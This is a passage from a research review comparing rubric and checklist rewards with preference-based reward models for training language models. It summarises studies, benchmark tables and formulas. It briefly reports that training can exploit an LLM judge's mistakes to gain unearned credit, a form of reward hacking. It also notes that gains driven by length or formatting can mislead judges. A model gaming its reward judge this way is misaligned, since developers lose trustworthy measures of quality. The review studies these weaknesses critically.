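Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write rubrics from reference answers and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In one medical example, a man with severe acidosis needs sodium bicarbonate. In the reference answer, the full correction is 780 units, but the recommended dose for the first four hours is only about 150. The rubric requires the formula, the lower dose and the reason for starting with less.

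Some reference answers contain much less. The reference for one chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, yet the model wrote seven criteria. One of them requires the answer to explain "immulcifiers", a word from the question that looks like a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Most of that rubric must have come from the question and the model's own idea of a good answer.

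The researchers compared a weighted sum of the criteria with a single overall rating from a judge that sees the whole rubric. Suppose the paracetamol rubric labels the correct dose as essential, the liver warning and the question about other medicines as important, and the unsafe combination as a pitfall. With the weighted sum, Answer B, which recommends the unsafe combination, gets 1.7 of the 3.3 available points, or 0.52. A judge giving an overall rating could treat the dangerous advice as disqualifying and give the answer 2 out of 10.

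The overall rating gave the best results. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. That fits the medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where an overall rating also did less damage than a weighted sum. The exact weights seem to matter less, since removing the importance labels in a separate test raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

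For comparison, the team trained other copies of the model on plain ratings, which the same judge gave without a rubric. Models trained with rubrics and an overall rating scored higher than these copies by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The advantage was small when the judge giving the plain ratings could also see the reference answer.

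In another experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested the models on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

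Rubrics written by physicians worked no better than those written by the model, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics for the test. But the model needed reference answers to write rubrics that good, so it depended on outside knowledge. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether rubrics made from reference answers would work as well in fields such as law, where professionals may disagree about the reference answer.

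GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training can exploit this judge's mistakes, so part of the HealthBench gain may be credit that a stronger judge would not give. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem because the questions have known answers. The results show that rubrics improve on ratings, but not whether they improve on preferences, because none of the models in these comparisons learned from a preference-based reward model.

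### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares checklists with preference-based reward models. The team started with 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Four small models answered each instruction, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways an answer could fail and wrote them as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight. In early runs, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response, so the team added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct, relevant answer in a suitable tone.

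The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The larger model scored both on every checklist item from 0 to 100, and a program also checked items such as required keywords. The answer with the higher weighted average score was treated as the better one. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences and trained the model on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

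The checklists were therefore used to create pairwise preferences before training began. In the comparison runs, an existing reward model, either Skywork or ArmoRM, picked the better answers instead.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (all formatting instructions followed, strict) | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
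| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

Checklists gave the most consistent results, but the paper's title is too strong. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and ArmoRM did better on AlpacaEval. The checklists' advantage was clearest on the first three benchmarks, which resemble checklists in testing whether an answer meets stated requirements. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare answers head to head.

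The checklist judge was also much larger than the reward models, with 72 billion parameters against 27 billion for Skywork and 8 billion for ArmoRM. To separate the effect of the checklist from that of the judge's size, the team had the same 72-billion-parameter model score answers without a checklist. Training on those scores gave worse results on every benchmark in the table, including 76.1 on InFoBench and 28.8 on AlpacaEval. In one example, where a user wanted a sentence translated into Spanish, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of garbled text when it had no checklist, but gave the translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0 when it had one.

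The reward models were generally better than checklists at predicting preferences on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On its safety questions, ArmoRM chose the preferred answer 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklists. Yet training with checklists produced a model that followed instructions better, so accuracy at predicting preferences doesn't reliably indicate how useful a reward will be in training.

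### Why the very best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible reason for this mismatch. It argues that errors in the reward for poor answers do little harm in training, while errors in the reward for the best answers do a great deal.

Training commonly increases the reward while penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is:

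$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_r$ is the trained model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rewards for the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by a factor 148 times as large as the factor for an answer with a reward of 0.5. Answers with rewards below 0.5 fall from 50% of the model's output to 0.7%.

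The chance that an answer from the trained model is better than one from the original model is:

$$\text{win rate}=\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

$q(u)$ is the true quality rank of the answer that the reward places at rank $u$, where 0 is the worst and 1 is the best. If the reward ranks every answer correctly, the win rate is 90%. Reversing the order of the worst half lowers the win rate only to 89.8%, but reversing the best half lowers it to about 60%, because the answers the reward ranks highest are then of middling quality.

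This argument applies to every kind of reward, including one from a reward model trained on preferences. It shows where a reward needs to be accurate, but not which method is more accurate there. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal result, which a short run may not reach.

A model rarely produces excellent answers, so comparing its answers with each other gives little information about excellent ones. Developers can collect excellent answers from stronger models, but a reward model may learn superficial features of those answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that rubrics are less vulnerable to this because their criteria concern only what matters to quality. But several excellent answers may meet the same criteria and tie.

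### Refining rubrics on excellent answers

They solve this by revising the rubric until it can separate strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge uses it to score a pool of answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 then reads the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to distinguish them. The process can repeat with the new rubric.

In one example, the patient probably has a dangerous blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this diagnosis, and each scored 18 out of 20. Only one recommended an urgent scan to confirm it. After GPT-4.1 revised the rubric, which included adding a criterion for the scan, that answer scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22.

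The team used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts. They also trained Bradley–Terry reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences and used those reward models to train the same base model. This comes closest to the fair comparison described at the start because the rubrics and preferences came from the same source, though that source was a language model rather than a group of experts.

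| Reward used in medical training | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between the base model's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Preferences between Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both sets of preferences | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First rubric, without revision | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised on one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised on four pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
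| Rubric revised on four pairs of answers from 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Using a rubric was not enough by itself to beat preferences, since the first rubric had a lower win rate than any of the preference rewards. In the most closely matched comparison, where GPT-4.1 saw one pair of Gemini answers per prompt, the rubric had a win rate of 26.5%, compared with 22.4% for preferences. Preferences between the base model's own answers gave almost the same win rate as that rubric, but a lower HealthBench score.

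The best rubric drew on more answers, from more models, than any of the preference rewards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained good reward models on far more data, up to 20 million examples, though such large datasets are hard to find in fields like medicine. The rubrics may also have had a stronger scorer during training, because GPT-4.1 mini applied them, while the preference reward models were based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

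GPT-4.1 also decided the win rates. This does not obviously favour either method, because GPT-4.1 had supplied the signals for both, but the win rates only measure which responses GPT-4.1 prefers. HealthBench provides a separate check based on physicians' criteria, although it is a rubric test.

The refined rubrics were still far from accurate on strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the first rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of winner in 40.3% of cases, counting ties as wrong. Revision on four Gemini pairs raised this to 49.2%. The rubric based on 16 models reached 47.9%, yet training with it produced the better model. The difference is small and could be chance, but it suggests that something besides accuracy on strong answers also matters.

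Refining the rubric on several varied pairs also let training run much longer before performance declined. With the first rubric, or one revised on a single pair, performance peaked early and then dropped quickly.

### A reward from about 100 expert judgments

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Human experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria for an LLM judge: preserving the meaning (35% of the rubric score), keeping important names and details (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%).

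They wanted a "dense" reward, meaning one that can take many values, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. If a reward is pass or fail and each of $G$ attempts has a chance $p$ of passing, the chance that all attempts get the same result is:

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If each attempt at a hard question has a 10% chance of success, eight independent attempts will all fail 43% of the time. A reward that also gives credit for near misses can still rank the failed attempts. By the same reasoning, a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 may produce more ties than a sum of many weighted criteria.

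| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Searches with an answer in the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results and expert rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 6 percentage points over pass-or-fail training. But pass-or-fail training produced worse searches than the original question, and the gain over the original question is only 2.1 points. Grading the search results produced almost all of the increase in groups with differing rewards. The rubric added little to that increase but still improved the searches, so its contribution probably came from what its criteria reward.

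The main test in this study checked whether the search found passages containing the answer, which has the advantage of not relying on a rubric. Two language models that had no part in training also rated the final answers higher. But the team trained and tested the model on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions, so the study doesn't show that the method works on financial documents. It also didn't compare the rubric with preferences or use the rubric without the search reward.

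The study suggests that a small amount of expert time can support training on many questions if experts explain their judgments. The team applied criteria from about 100 graded examples to a training set of 79,000 questions. A hundred preferences without explanations would probably be far too few to train a conventional reward model, though an LLM judge might learn something from them as examples.

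### Whose judgments did these studies compare?

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared criteria and preferences using human feedback on the same answers. The team used a public dataset of paragraph-long feedback on individual answers, written by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model converted the feedback into yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was readable. The team kept a judgment only if other annotators had raised a similar point, which cut about 1.2 million judgments to 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority agreed with the conversion in 88.9% of cases.

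The team then trained reward models to predict whether an answer satisfied a given principle. They report that these models can outperform a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and answers. This result measures how well reward models choose between answers, which the RewardBench results suggest is an imperfect guide to how useful they are for training. The annotators also gave more information by writing a paragraph than by picking a winner, so the advantage may come from their explanations rather than from the use of criteria.

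| Study | Source of the criteria | Preferences in the comparison | Final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Language models, and physicians in one run | None | Physicians' rubrics and multiple choice |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Language model | Existing general-purpose reward models | Checks of stated requirements and head-to-head comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's choices | Head-to-head comparisons and experts' rubrics |
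| Bansal and colleagues | Experts' grades and explanations | None | Search results and overall ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | Annotators' written feedback | Human preferences on the same answers | Choosing the better of two answers |

Yang and colleagues designed JudgmentBench partly to make a more direct training comparison possible. But its 30 tasks are very few for training, and the lawyers used rubrics that other experts had written, which barely distinguished between the drafts. A full test would need the same experts to write the criteria and compare the answers, spending equal time on each. Other experts would then need to judge the resulting models without a rubric.

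## Can criteria be recovered from experts' comparisons?

An expert can usually choose between two answers faster than they can write a rubric, so several teams have tried to work out the rubric from the choices. Inverse Constitutional AI and PReMISE look for principles that apply to many prompts. Other methods are designed to produce criteria for a particular question, which developers can use to score answers or train a model.

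Most of these methods follow a similar procedure. A language model reads a question with the preferred and rejected answers and proposes criteria that separate the two. An LLM judge then compares the answers using those criteria, and the method keeps the criteria only if the judge picks the preferred answer. The method also merges overlapping criteria. Many teams then train a smaller model on the resulting rubrics to write rubrics for new questions.

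Suppose a language model is given the paracetamol question, the two answers and the physician's choice of A. Answer A asks about other medicines, while Answer B warns about liver damage but recommends an unsafe combination. The model could propose the criteria "asks about other medicines" and "avoids unsafe combinations", and each would favour A.

The model would probably not recover the physician's other two criteria. Both answers give the correct maximum dose, so comparing them doesn't show that the dose matters, even though it was worth the most points. The liver warning favours Answer B, which the physician rejected. More pairs could recover both criteria, for example one where only one answer gives the correct dose and another where the answers differ only in the liver warning. But comparisons can't reveal a criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails.

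### Testing criteria on the pair that produced them

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used this procedure to write rubrics for about 35,700 prompts. Each rubric contains hard rules, which are explicit in the prompt, and principles, which describe more general qualities. One prompt is to give the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The rubric requires a negative form, the original meaning apart from the negation, and the original grammatical structure.

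Both answers are negative sentences, so the first criterion arguably does little to distinguish them. The method can still keep that criterion because it tests the rubric only as a whole.

The test is also easy to pass when it uses only one pair, because a judge guessing with a useless rubric will still pick the preferred answer half the time. The chance of guessing $n$ independent choices correctly is $0.5^n$, or about 0.1% for ten pairs. Testing a criterion on many pairs therefore gives much stronger evidence, but testing 1,000 useless criteria should still produce about one that matches all ten choices by chance.

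The rubrics helped a model predict choices. Rubric-RM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them, averaged 70.1 across several tests of choosing the better answer. Its base model averaged 57.7 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without this training.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the model writes any criteria. The model first analyses each answer on the qualities relevant to the question, quoting the passages that support its analysis. It then turns the differences between the answers into a short rubric. With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% accuracy on three benchmarks. The judge averaged 79.0% when the rubric writer had learned from rubrics produced without the analysis, and 76.4% with no rubric.

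The test has another weakness, because a judge that is already right 76% of the time would approve about three-quarters of rubrics that had no effect on its decisions.

*CDRRM* also reports that many recovered criteria are unnecessary. Most rubrics in the existing data it examined had at least seven criteria, but randomly deleting a few criteria from the training data changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. A rubric can therefore predict choices well even if some of its criteria don't contribute to the prediction.

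Training the rubric writer on 1,000 examples gave an average of 85.6%, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 86.0%. The writer may mainly have learned how to write a useful rubric, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach it what people prefer across so many subjects.

In one case, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. The preferred answer is a short paragraph, and the rejected answer is a long report that stops mid-sentence. The judge chose the report without a rubric but the paragraph with one, because the rubric required a complete answer and banned headings and bullet points the user hadn't requested. Incompleteness is a convincing reason to reject the report, but the formatting ban is more doubtful because many people would accept headings in an executive summary.

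During training, CDRRM's rubric writer receives the question and both answers. It can therefore learn to write criteria that fit any differences between those answers, including ones people would not have cared about. After training, the rubric writer in *OpenRubrics* receives only the question, so it must write criteria without the answers.

### Training the rubric writer to predict choices

A team can also use the recorded choices to train the rubric writer directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with Rubric-ARM, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. One model writes a rubric from the question alone, and a second model, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if the judge's choice matches the recorded one and 0 if it doesn't. The judge gets the same reward,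 plus another for addressing every criterion before it decides.

The researchers train the judge while keeping the rubric writer fixed, then swap. Changing both at once would make it hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the rubric or the judge. Training the judge first gave an average of 74.8 on the team's tests, compared with 72.4 for training the rubric writer first. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 on the same tests.

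In one example, the prompt describes the suffering that wars cause and asks whether a thumb war is violent. One judge model preferred an answer that discusses war in general. Rubric-ARM's judge chose the other answer because its rubric required the response to address thumb wars directly.

The method also worked as a training signal. Xu and colleagues used several reward methods to create preferences for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, then averaged four measures from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The average was 41.0 before training, 47.9 with the Skywork reward model, 48.6 with Rubric-RM and 51.7 with Rubric-ARM. Skywork was trained on different preferences, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rubrics.

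Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected more than 5,000 questions in fields such as law, business, science and health, with two AI-written reports for each. At least three annotators compared each pair, and the majority decided which report was better.

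The rubric writer gets a reward of +1 if its weighted criteria score the preferred report higher and −1 otherwise. A rubric that scores the preferred report 0.71 and the other 0.70 therefore gets the same reward as one that scores them 0.90 and 0.30. Another language model adds a reward for rubrics that look coherent, relevant and comprehensive, and the writer loses a point if its output doesn't follow the required format.

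In tests on new pairs, rubrics from the trained rubric writer separated preferred from rejected reports better than generic rubrics or rubrics from a model that was only prompted. Using them as rewards also improved report-writing systems.

But the rubric writer could learn little from these comparisons about how much the annotators would have penalized obvious factual errors, disorganized citations or superficial reasoning. People and a language model had removed reports with those faults before the annotators made any comparisons, in order to get close, informative ones.

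### How close do recovered criteria come to human ones?

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares recovered criteria with rubrics that people wrote for the same questions. It argues that language models usually write rubrics that describe good answers in general, for example as clear and complete, but a judge needs criteria that separate two answers of similar quality.

Their method, SVR, keeps a shared bank of criteria and selects up to six for each question. A judge checks whether each answer meets a criterion and which answer is better on it. These verdicts become a number $z$, which is 1.25 if only Answer A meets the criterion and is also the better answer on it, and −1.25 in the opposite case. If both answers meet the criterion, $z$ is 0.25 or −0.25, depending on which is better. The method then calculates a margin between the answers:

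$$F=v_1z_1+v_2z_2+\cdots+v_nz_n$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ for this question. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for avoiding unsafe combinations, 0.3 for asking about other medicines and 0.4 for the liver warning. Paracetamol Answer A wins on the first two criteria and loses on the third, so $F$ is 1.25 × (0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4), or 0.875. Training adjusts the weights to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ln(1+e^{-F})$$

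A Bradley–Terry reward model minimizes this same quantity, with $F$ as the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0.875 means a 71% chance that A wins. SVR therefore resembles the regressions that psychologists used to infer experts' weights, except that a language model proposes the criteria and the weights can change from one question to the next.

After each round of fitting, SVR looks for pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly right, where the preferred answer's margin is 0.2 or less. A language model also creates difficult pairs by writing plausible but worse versions of the preferred answers. SVR uses both kinds of pair to find new criteria, then removes those that are rarely useful or repeat others. Its name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary depends on the hardest cases.

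The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs selected because superficial features often mislead judges. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the pairs with different criteria.

| Criteria given to the judge | Preferred answer chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge | 59.0% |
| Six SVR criteria, equal weights | 64.3% |
| One SVR criterion | 81.5% |
| Six SVR criteria, fitted weights | 82.8% |
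| Human-written rubric | 83.1% |

SVR came within 0.3 points of the human rubrics, and its accuracy with four other judges ranged from 77.4% to 82.4%. But one criterion did almost as well as six, so a six-item rubric may make a decision look more detailed than it was.

The weights also mattered much more than in Dawes's studies, where equal weights predicted well. Dawes combined a few factors that experts already knew were relevant, whereas SVR selects from about 1,000 criteria proposed by a model, many of which may not matter for a given question.

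Similar accuracy doesn't mean that SVR recovered the criteria people had written. The two sets of criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. SVR was right on 152 of these and the human rubrics on 155. SVR was wrong on 17.2% of all pairs and the human rubrics on 16.9%. If those errors were independent, the two methods would disagree on:

$$0.172\times0.831+0.169\times0.828\approx28.3\%$$

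The actual figure is only slightly lower. If SVR had found the same criteria in different words, the two methods should have failed on many of the same pairs. Some of the disagreement could also come from mistakes by the judge, which Sun and colleagues found unreliable when applying long human-written checklists.

Two examples show which criteria SVR missed. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text, because its criteria covered structure and coherence but not whether the answer had done the task. The human rubric explicitly required a revised text. When another user pasted 29 numbers without explanation, SVR ranked a confident calculation higher, while the human rubric gave credit for asking what the user wanted. Such criteria may be hard to recover because both answers in most training pairs at least attempt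 the task.

The human rubrics also had weaknesses. For a request to write a short email, the human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose a longer reply that covered topics the user hadn't mentioned. SVR's criteria favoured the shorter reply, which people had preferred.

SVR trailed the human rubrics most on safety, where its accuracy was 83.8% and theirs was 92.5%. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria in its bank concerned safety, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of training pairs about refusing requests. On three general benchmarks for reward models, SVR averaged 87.2%, almost the same as the judge without a rubric (87.0%) and below Skywork (90.3%). The criteria therefore helped mainly on pairs that had been difficult for the judge.

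### Finding new criteria as a model changes

A fixed rubric can also become outdated during training, because the model may develop faults that its first answers didn't have. For example, a model may start calling its own advice the most relevant, which can lead a judge to mark a relevance criterion as met.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria as these changes appear. Its method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a human-written rubric. At each training step, the language model o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from a control model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the rubric and uses the longer version to score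 the answers.

One rubric for a chemistry question gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. Two answers say this, but one adds an unnecessary detail about solubility, and the other explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric gives both full marks. Comparing the answers can lead to new criteria that reward the useful explanation or discourage the unnecessary detail.

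The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts and reported gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
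| Human-written, plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing answers worked better than asking o3-mini to find new criteria in one answer at a time. But the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 8.6 points, shrinks to 2.4 points when adjusted for length. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the gain.

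In a separate run on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts with expert-written rubrics, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with the human rubrics alone to 38.1% with OnlineRubrics. The score on new questions with expert-written rubrics rose from 39.2 to 41.5. These gains are smaller, but they come from tests with known answers or human-written criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to look for missing criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric leaves out. The error in the direction of a training step is then at most:

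$$c\,(|w_1|+|w_2|+\cdots+|w_m|)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the weights of the missing criteria, and $c$ depends on the model being trained. If the missing weights are 5, 3 and 2, finding the first criterion cuts the limit from $10c$ to $5c$. But then adding an irrelevant criterion with a weight of 4 would raise the limit to $9c$, so the argument supports adding criteria only if they are correct.

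In OnlineRubrics, the answers are compared by o3-mini rather than a person. The model decides which differences matter and which answer handles them better, so the new criteria reflect its judgment, guided by the human-written rubric, rather than preferences recovered from people's choices.

### What does a successful prediction show?

A criterion can predict experts' choices without being the reason for them, as with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. When an LLM judge applies the criteria, its mistakes can even make the wrong criterion predict choices better than the right one. Suppose physicians choose only by medical accuracy, and the more accurate answer is also longer in 80% of pairs. "Prefer the longer answer" will predict 80% of their choices. If the judge identifies the more accurate answer only 75% of the time, "prefer the more accurate answer" will predict 75%. A method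 that keeps the better predictor would keep length and discard accuracy, the physicians' actual reason.

Pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter would reveal the mistake. Length would predict none of those choices, while the accuracy criterion should still predict about 75%. JudgmentBench similarly lengthened the weaker legal drafts, and RubricBench includes many pairs where superficial features point to the wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM on RubricBench, its accuracy was 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Replacing its judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised this only to 52.0%. Rubric-ARM's good results on other benchmarks therefore don't show that it had learned the reasons behind people's choices.

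Some of SVR's own criteria are likely only correlates of quality. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format, such as whether the answer puts the program in a marked code block. The researchers say that choices between programs in the training data often depended more on presentation than on correctness. As a result, a well-presented program that doesn't work can beat a less tidy one that does.

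Other criteria are too specific to reuse. One requires the exact formula for the probability of hitting two shots out of four, and another mentions a calculation with an elapsed time of 30 minutes. These may explain one choice correctly but don't help with other questions.

The bank's labels can also mislead readers about how SVR makes decisions. Of SVR's 45,693 selections in the RubricBench evaluation, only 32 were code criteria and two were science and mathematics criteria. Yet its accuracy was above 82% in both areas. It must have judged most of those pairs with criteria from other categories, so an auditor would learn little from the code criteria about why SVR preferred one program to another.

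A recovered criterion can also describe a real influence on experts' choices that the experts might reject. In Evans and colleagues' study, for example, some family doctors were reluctant to treat smokers. Showing that a factor predicts choices does not establish that it should count.

### Whose criteria are they?

Most of these studies did not start with choices by experts in the subject.

| Method | Source of the choices |
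|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | Public preference datasets, reward models and automatic checks |
| CDRRM | Examples from OpenRubrics |
| Rubric-ARM | General-purpose examples from OpenRubrics |
| SVR | Human annotators, in the public HelpSteer3 dataset |
| Lv and colleagues | 16 annotators with at least a master's degree |
| OnlineRubrics | No recorded choices; o3-mini compares the answers |

For the medical questions in *OpenRubrics*, several language models wrote answers and two reward models picked the best and worst. The resulting criteria describe how the answers those reward models rated high differ from the ones they rated low, which may not match what physicians value. CDRRM has the same problem because it takes its examples from *OpenRubrics*.

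Lv and colleagues come closest to using expert judgment. Their annotators could read long reports critically but rotated across questions from many fields, so someone without any medical training might compare medical reports. The researchers also say their tests measure how useful the rubrics are for scoring and training and do not directly check each criterion.

The other studies also judge recovered criteria mainly by how well they predict choices or improve a model. A more direct test would be to show the criteria to the experts who made the choices and ask whether each one is correct, relevant and important. The experts could also compare pairs of answers that differ on only one criterion, which would test whether that criterion actually affects their decisions.

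In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts independently vote to keep or delete each proposed criterion for a medical consultation and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion stays only if at least two of them vote to keep it. The team then merges overlapping criteria and revises the rest using the experts' comments. Researchers could review criteria recovered from preferences in the same way, although experts might approve a sensible criterion that had never influenced their choices.

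Researchers can also compare recovered criteria with an existing rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) does this for criteria learned from experts' comments on parts of a text, which give more information than a choice between two texts. Refining the rubrics increased the share of reference criteria they covered in five of six professional fields and did not reduce it in the sixth. But the share of learned criteria that matched the reference fell slightly on average. Some of the unmatched criteria may be mistakes, and others may be useful points missing from the reference rubric, so an expert would still need to read them.

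## Does using both signals together beat using one?

A developer who recovers criteria from comparisons then scores with the resulting rubric alone. A developer can instead use both signals in scoring, for example by having a judge compare two answers on one criterion at a time. Examiners do this in Gray and colleagues' multi-criteria version of comparative judgment, and a language model can do it too.

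### Comparing answers criterion by criterion

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, built a judge of this kind at Alibaba. They start with a "meta-rubric", a written guide to choosing criteria, weighting them and recognizing unacceptable faults. A language model reads a question and two answers, lists the main differences between the answers, and uses the guide to write weighted criteria about those differences. It then compares the answers on each criterion, giving a score $v$ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (it is much better). The weighted average decides the winner:

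$$s=\frac{w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\cdots+w_nv_n}{w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_n}$$

OnlineRubrics also compares answers to find criteria, but then scores each answer separately.

For the paracetamol question, the model might write criteria for avoiding unsafe combinations (weight 5), warning about liver damage (3) and asking about other medicines (2). If Answer A scores 2, −2 and 1 on these criteria, then $s$ is (10 − 6 + 2)/10, or 0.6, and A wins. As with ordinary preferences, anything the two answers share, even a dangerous dose, doesn't affect the result. Jia and colleagues add separate checks on each answer, but only for requirements a program can verify, such as a word limit.

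The system averaged 89.4 on four tests of choosing the better answer, using a 235-billion-parameter judge. The best open reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork, averaged 84.3. A fairer comparison uses the same model, Qwen3-8B, for both methods.

| Test | Skywork reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| PPE Preference (Chinese) | 76.4 | 73.5 |
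| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The rubric system did better than the reward model on RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The reward model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, predicted people's choices better on PPE. Part of the rubric system's advantage may come from reasoning in words before deciding, which this kind of reward model doesn't do.

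Comparing answers also seems to have helped. When the 235-billion-parameter judge followed the same principles but scored each answer separately, its average fell from 89.4 to 86.1. When it wrote the criteria without seeing the answers, its RewardBench v2 score fell from 90.7 to 86.2. But the main results don't include the same judge comparing answers without a rubric, so they don't show how much the criteria added.

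The study has better evidence that preferences can improve criteria. The team began with an expert-written guide and had another model propose additions, deletions and changes. They kept the versions that best predicted about 2,000 human preferences, which did not overlap with the test questions. The RewardBench v2 score was 85.4 with the original guide and 90.7 with the revised one.

### Letting the judge reject a bad rubric

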